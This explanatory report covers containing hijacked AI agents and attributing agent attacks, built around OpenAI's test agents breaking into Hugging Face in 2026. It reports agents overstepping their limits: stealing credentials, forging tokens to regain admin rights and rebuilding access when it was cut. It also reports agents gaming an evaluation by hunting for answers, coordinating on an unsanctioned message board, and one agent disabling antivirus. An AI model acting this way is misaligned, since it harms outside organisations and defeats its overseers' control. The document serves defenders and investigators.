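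## Containing the attack and working out who was behind it

The owner of a hijacked agent has to stop the harm before finding out who caused it. But hastily switching the agent off or reinstalling it may destroy the only record of the attacker's instructions and so ruin the investigation.

The best-documented response so far followed an intrusion in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face. Both companies faced decisions that the owner of a hijacked agent would also face. These agents had not been hijacked, since nobody outside OpenAI was controlling them, but Hugging Face's responders did not know that at the time.

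### The response in order

Suppose one of the manufacturer's 40 partners calls about a delivery address that nobody there changed. The support agent's record shows that the agent changed it after reading a hostile email. The manufacturer could respond as follows:

1. Stop outward actions. Suspend the agent's mail account, block it on the ordering network and cut its machine's other connections, using controls that the agent cannot change. Pause its schedule so that no new session starts, but leave the machine on.
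2. Preserve the agent's current context, memory, startup files, scheduled tasks and logs, along with the hostile email. Copy them with ordinary system tools, because an agent asked to export its own memory would read the attacker's text again. Turn off automatic deletion, and ask the ordering network and the AI provider to keep their records too.
3. Revoke every credential that the agent held or could have found, including any key that can create new ones.
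4. Check connected agents. Search the files and memory of every agent that reads what this one writes, even if it seems to be working normally.
5. Warn downstream victims. Tell each partner what the agent sent or changed, when, and what to do about it. Use the phone or another account, since the partners have no reason to trust the agent's mailbox.
6. Rebuild the agent from files that someone has checked line by line. The latest backup may already contain the attacker's text. Close the route the attacker used before reconnecting anything.
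7. Restore access in steps. The agent might spend a few days reading mail and drafting replies for a person to send, then get tokens for a few partners, and only later for all 40.

The order can change with the attack. If the attacker has copied a token, they can keep using it after the agent is stopped, so the manufacturer has to revoke the token at the same time as it stops the agent. If the agent has sent a false notice of changed bank details, the recipients need a call immediately, before they pay.

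Analysing the preserved logs can take a lot of work. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a log of more than 17,000 recorded events, which the company analysed with AI agents in hours rather than days. It first tried commercial models, but they blocked the requests because these contained real attack commands and the models' safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own machines, which also avoided sending the stolen credentials in the log outside the company. It advises other organisations to have such a model ready before an incident.

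OpenAI's first attempt at containment shows the risk of rebuilding too soon. On 5 July its responders found that agents had taken control of an internal server that supplied software packages. They took the server offline, preserved its storage and revoked the agents' credentials. A rebuilt server was running the next day, and OpenAI resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July. By 8 July agents had reached the internet again. The rebuild had fixed the problems that the leaders of the response knew about, but according to OpenAI, they had not yet understood that the agents were using the server to exchange messages.

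### Why a restart can make things worse

Restarting a compromised agent reloads any line the attacker has added to its startup files. A scheduled task or a heartbeat file can bring back the attacker's instructions a few minutes later. The restart may also erase the current session's context, which could be the only copy of the attacker's latest instructions if the owner does not record prompts.

A sandbox that discards all changes is an exception, but restarting it before making a copy still destroys evidence. If investigators need to see how the agent behaves, they can run a copy on an isolated machine with fake credentials.

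Starting with a clean agent does not help if the old one left useful material where the new one can read it. On 19 July, agents in a separate OpenAI test found material left by the earlier activity, including an encrypted signing key, the means to decrypt it and code for forging access tokens. They used these to make themselves administrators of the package server again. These agents ran on a different model and needed no hidden program on the server, so a search for malware would not have prevented this. Replacing the signing key would have made the forged tokens useless.

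### Cutting access at once or watching briefly

Responders to an ordinary intrusion sometimes watch the attacker before acting, because closing one route too early alerts the attacker, who may switch to another. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *How an OpenAI Agent Breached Hugging Face* reports that the agent rebuilt its access whenever defenders closed one route. This is a good reason to find as many routes as possible and close them together.

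However, delaying containment to watch a hijacked agent may harm outsiders. The support agent handles six tasks an hour, so watching it for an hour could expose six more partners, none of whom agreed to the risk.

The manufacturer can avoid most of this by blocking the agent's outward actions before watching it. The mail server could queue the agent's outgoing messages while still delivering incoming email, so the attacker's new orders would arrive but nobody outside would receive the results. The attacker may notice the silence within minutes, but by then the responders may have learned which accounts and addresses to block. Leaving outward access open while watching is hard to justify unless the agent can reach only systems that the owner controls and can restore.

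On 27 June, a monitoring tool detected agents scanning OpenAI's research network, and responders traced the activity to a cyber evaluation. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop it. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI missed or failed to act on several warnings during this period. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

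On 19 July, responders began stopping the evaluation at 17:37 UTC, about five and a half hours after an alert at 12:03. In that time, agents read 956 secrets from OpenAI's cloud credential store, including some belonging to its security monitoring tool. They also took control of an underlying machine and created a new administrator account. The responders were investigating rather than deliberately watching the agents, but the delay gave the agents as much extra time as deliberate watching would have.

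OpenAI now expects its staff to pause the activity that triggered a serious alert if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An owner could adopt a similar rule for any agent that can contact outsiders, and might set a shorter limit for one that sends payment details.

### Three explanations for an attack by an agent

An attack that comes from an agent has three possible explanations. An outsider may have hijacked the agent. Its owner, or someone with permission to use it, may have told it to attack. Or the agent may have attacked without being asked to, while pursuing a task.

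The downstream victim usually sees the same damage in all three cases, so the evidence that separates them is mostly in the owner's records:

| Evidence | An outsider hijacked it | Its owner or user directed it | It acted without an attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the agent read before the first harmful step | Outside text that asks for the step | A request for it from a known account | Its ordinary task and harmless material |
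| Changes to startup files and memory | Lines that lead back to outside text or an unfamiliar login | Lines that a member of staff added | None, or notes the agent wrote for its task |
| Where the results went | To an account or address unrelated to the task | To the person who made the request, or an associate | Back into the task |
| Repeated tests on an isolated copy, without the suspect text or request | The attack usually stops | The attack usually stops | The attack may happen again |

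No single row is conclusive. An outsider who has stolen an employee's password will look like a user, so when a request comes from a known account, investigators need to check where the login came from and talk to the employee. An attacker may have deleted the web page that contained the instructions. Agents that work together can also leave one another notes that look planted, as OpenAI's did.

More than one explanation of an attack can be partly right. In Irregular's test with the backup agent, an outsider supplied the malware, but the agent chose to switch off the antivirus. Investigators in such a case need to establish separately who set the goal and who chose the method. They need the first to know whether there is an attacker to shut out, and the second to judge whether the agent would be safe to use again once the attacker is gone.

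The agent's owner also has an interest in who is blamed. A company whose employee misused an agent might prefer to say that somebody hijacked it, and the victim cannot check this without the company's logs. The claim is easier to test if an outside investigator holds copies of the logs that were made early.

### Why an address leads only to the last machine

A server records the network address of the machine that connects to it, but not the address of any other machine controlling that one. If an attacker in one country uses a compromised agent in a second to attack a company in a third, the company's logs contain only the agent's address. The agent's owner may know nothing about the attack.

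Investigators trace the attack back one machine at a time, and each step requires another organisation's help because whoever runs the machine holds its records. Times, filenames and stolen credentials help match one set of records with another. The address the attack came from is useful for blocking traffic and deciding whom to call first, but retaliating against it would probably harm another victim.

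The Hugging Face attack passed through a machine of this kind. A customer of Modal, a company that rents out cloud computing power, was running a public application for testing code. Axios' *OpenAI's agents hacked second account during model testing* (2026) quotes Modal's explanation that the customer had published an "unauthenticated endpoint", which let anyone on the internet run code without logging in. OpenAI's agents took full control of the application's container and, according to the Hugging Face timeline that Willison quotes, used it as a base for the entire campaign.

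Anyone who traced the container's address would have found Modal, and then Modal's customer, but neither had attacked anyone. The agents also used a stolen key to add the container to Hugging Face's private network, so some of their later requests would have seemed to come from inside the company. The infected machines checked a public dataset on Hugging Face's own site every five seconds for further orders from the agents, so they did not need to connect to OpenAI.

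Modal said its platform was not compromised, and OpenAI reported the same. The weakness was in the customer's application, which did not require a login, much like the open model servers that attackers use without permission. Requiring a login would have blocked this way in.

### How the companies identified the source

Hugging Face first learned of the attack from its own monitoring, in which a language model sorts security alerts and looks for connections between them. Its investigators found that a malicious dataset had run code on one of the machines that process uploads. The intruder then collected credentials from there and moved into other internal systems over a weekend. The number and pattern of actions suggested that the intruder was an autonomous agent.

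When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it did not know whose agent was responsible or which model the agent used. It referred to an "attacker" and considered two possibilities for the model, a commercial one with its safeguards bypassed or an unrestricted open-weight one. It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement. Its interpretation was reasonable given what it could see, and it was right that an agent was involved. But the agent came from a company testing its own unreleased model with some safeguards turned off, which neither possibility covered.

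OpenAI was slow to recognise its own part. On 17 July it contacted Hugging Face as an ordinary customer, to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. The connection emerged on 20 July, after OpenAI began investigating the alert on its own network:

1. OpenAI found that its agents had been storing files in an account at an outside service, which it has not named. The account belonged to a user whose login details had leaked onto the internet.
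2. Among the files preserved from that account were credentials for Hugging Face. OpenAI contacted the company so that it could replace them.
3. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them, because the intruder had stolen them.
4. Hugging Face had also found the name of OpenAI's package server, and the same outside account, in its own investigation.

Any one of these matches could have had another explanation, since two attackers can steal the same credential and an attacker can plant a misleading server name. Together, the matches were strong evidence, and each company needed the other's records to see it. Willison points out that OpenAI learned it was responsible only because it had asked for the credentials to be revoked, a request it made to protect a possible victim. OpenAI announced its role the next day, five days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

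The matches showed whose agents had carried out the attack, but not why. The evaluation asked the agents to exploit flaws in software, but they tried to get the answers from Hugging Face instead. This is the main evidence that they acted without an attacker. The 198 tasks that no model had ever solved made up 22% of the 898 tasks in the evaluation, but 93% of those the agents discussed with one another. That fits agents trying to complete tasks that no model had solved much better than it fits an outsider using them to steal from Hugging Face.

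OpenAI had directed the agents to practise attacks on assigned targets, but there is no evidence that anyone at the company told them to attack Hugging Face. Hugging Face's chief executive said he strongly believed there was no malicious intent, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

Most of this evidence comes from OpenAI, which had a stake in the conclusion. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), from the research groups METR and Redwood Research, provide a partial check. They spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour, mainly between 7 and 13 July, and they also describe agents coordinating the attack through an unsanctioned message board. Their review did not cover the earlier incidents in training or the later break-in to OpenAI's own systems.

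*OpenAI Agents Hijack Another Victim Website* (Townsend, 2026) reports a smaller case, in which OpenAI agents made between 15,000 and 18,000 edits to a small German wiki over three months and resisted a moderator's efforts to remove them. Without a security team, a moderator could easily mistake this for the work of a determined human vandal or an ordinary spam program.

### Who is legally responsible

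The law is clearer about the attacker than about anyone whose agent or machine the attacker used:

| Party | Largely settled | Still argued |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker | Knowingly breaking into someone's computer is a crime, with or without an agent | Little, once investigators can prove who it was |
| Agent's owner | Must report certain breaches of personal data and keep its contracts | When it has to compensate a downstream victim for careless security |
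| AI provider | Has the same duties for the data it holds, and must answer valid legal demands | How far it is liable for what its models do, in its own tests or for customers |
| Host | Has the same duties for the data it holds | Whether it must look for customers' insecure applications |

US and UK laws on computer intrusion generally require intent or knowledge, so an owner that did not know its agent had been hijacked would not normally be guilty of the attacker's crime. A downstream victim might still bring a civil claim arguing that the owner was negligent. The outcome could depend on whether the owner should have foreseen the harm and what precautions were reasonable. An owner that gave an agent access to 40 companies and ignored a warning would be in a weaker position than one that limited the agent's access and acted quickly.

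Breach-notification rules depend mainly on whose personal data was exposed, not on whether someone used an agent. In the UK, an organisation that controls personal data must normally report a breach to the regulator within 72 hours of learning of it, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. If the risk is high, it must also tell the people affected. A supplier that only handles data for another organisation must tell that organisation without undue delay. Every US state has its own notification law, and deadlines and the types of data covered vary between states.

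These notification rules may not require the manufacturer to warn a customer if its agent sends the customer a false bank notice without exposing any personal data. The manufacturer's contract with the customer might require a warning, and a prompt one could prevent the loss whether or not it is required. If the attacker also had the agent search the mailbox, the notification rules may apply. The manufacturer needs legal advice on the first day, because a deadline may already be running.

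Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that by 30 September OpenAI had notified 100 outside organisations about misconduct by its models. The company notified an organisation when a model had bypassed the organisation's security controls, might have made an online service less available, or had otherwise harmed a website or service. These criteria for deciding whom to notify cover harm to outsiders that a rule about personal data might not.

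**The state attorneys general** have made the most detailed public demands. On 3 August, those of 15 states wrote to OpenAI about the intrusion. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they asked the company to:

- preserve 11 categories of records, including those on earlier intrusions, on notes that agents left for one another and on staff concerns about safeguards;
- protect employees who report unlawful or harmful activity;
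- stop all internal evaluations that prompt its models to carry out advanced attacks, until it can show that it can run them safely.

The attorneys general alleged in their letter that OpenAI "may have violated" consumer protection, data privacy and other laws, relying largely on press reports and Hugging Face's account. The letter was not a court order, but they warned that failing to preserve records could lead to penalties if the matter went to court.

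Some states then subpoenaed OpenAI. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to find out whether the company had broken the state's Deceptive Trade Practices Act. California followed by early October, and Baker (2026), in *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack*, reported a subpoena from Delaware, which had approved OpenAI's for-profit restructuring a year earlier. A subpoena compels a company to provide information but does not establish that the company broke the law.

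Consumer-protection law may not fit the case well, because it mainly concerns how a business treats consumers, and the main victim here was another company. The states might argue that OpenAI misled the public about its safety measures, or that the stolen data put their residents at risk. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says more broadly that developers have a "moral and legal responsibility" to ensure that their models do not carry out or enable cyberattacks, during testing or afterwards. This is a prosecutor's position for now, but if courts accept it, it could affect providers whose models attackers use through hijacked agents.

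The law on hosts is also uneven. The EU's Digital Services Act generally protects a company that stores material for customers from liability for illegal activity it does not know about, as long as it acts quickly once it finds out. It is less clear how this applies to a rented container that an intruder uses to attack someone else. Modal's statement that its platform was not compromised is about the security of its service and does not settle whether a host, or the customer who left the endpoint open, owes anything to the next victim.
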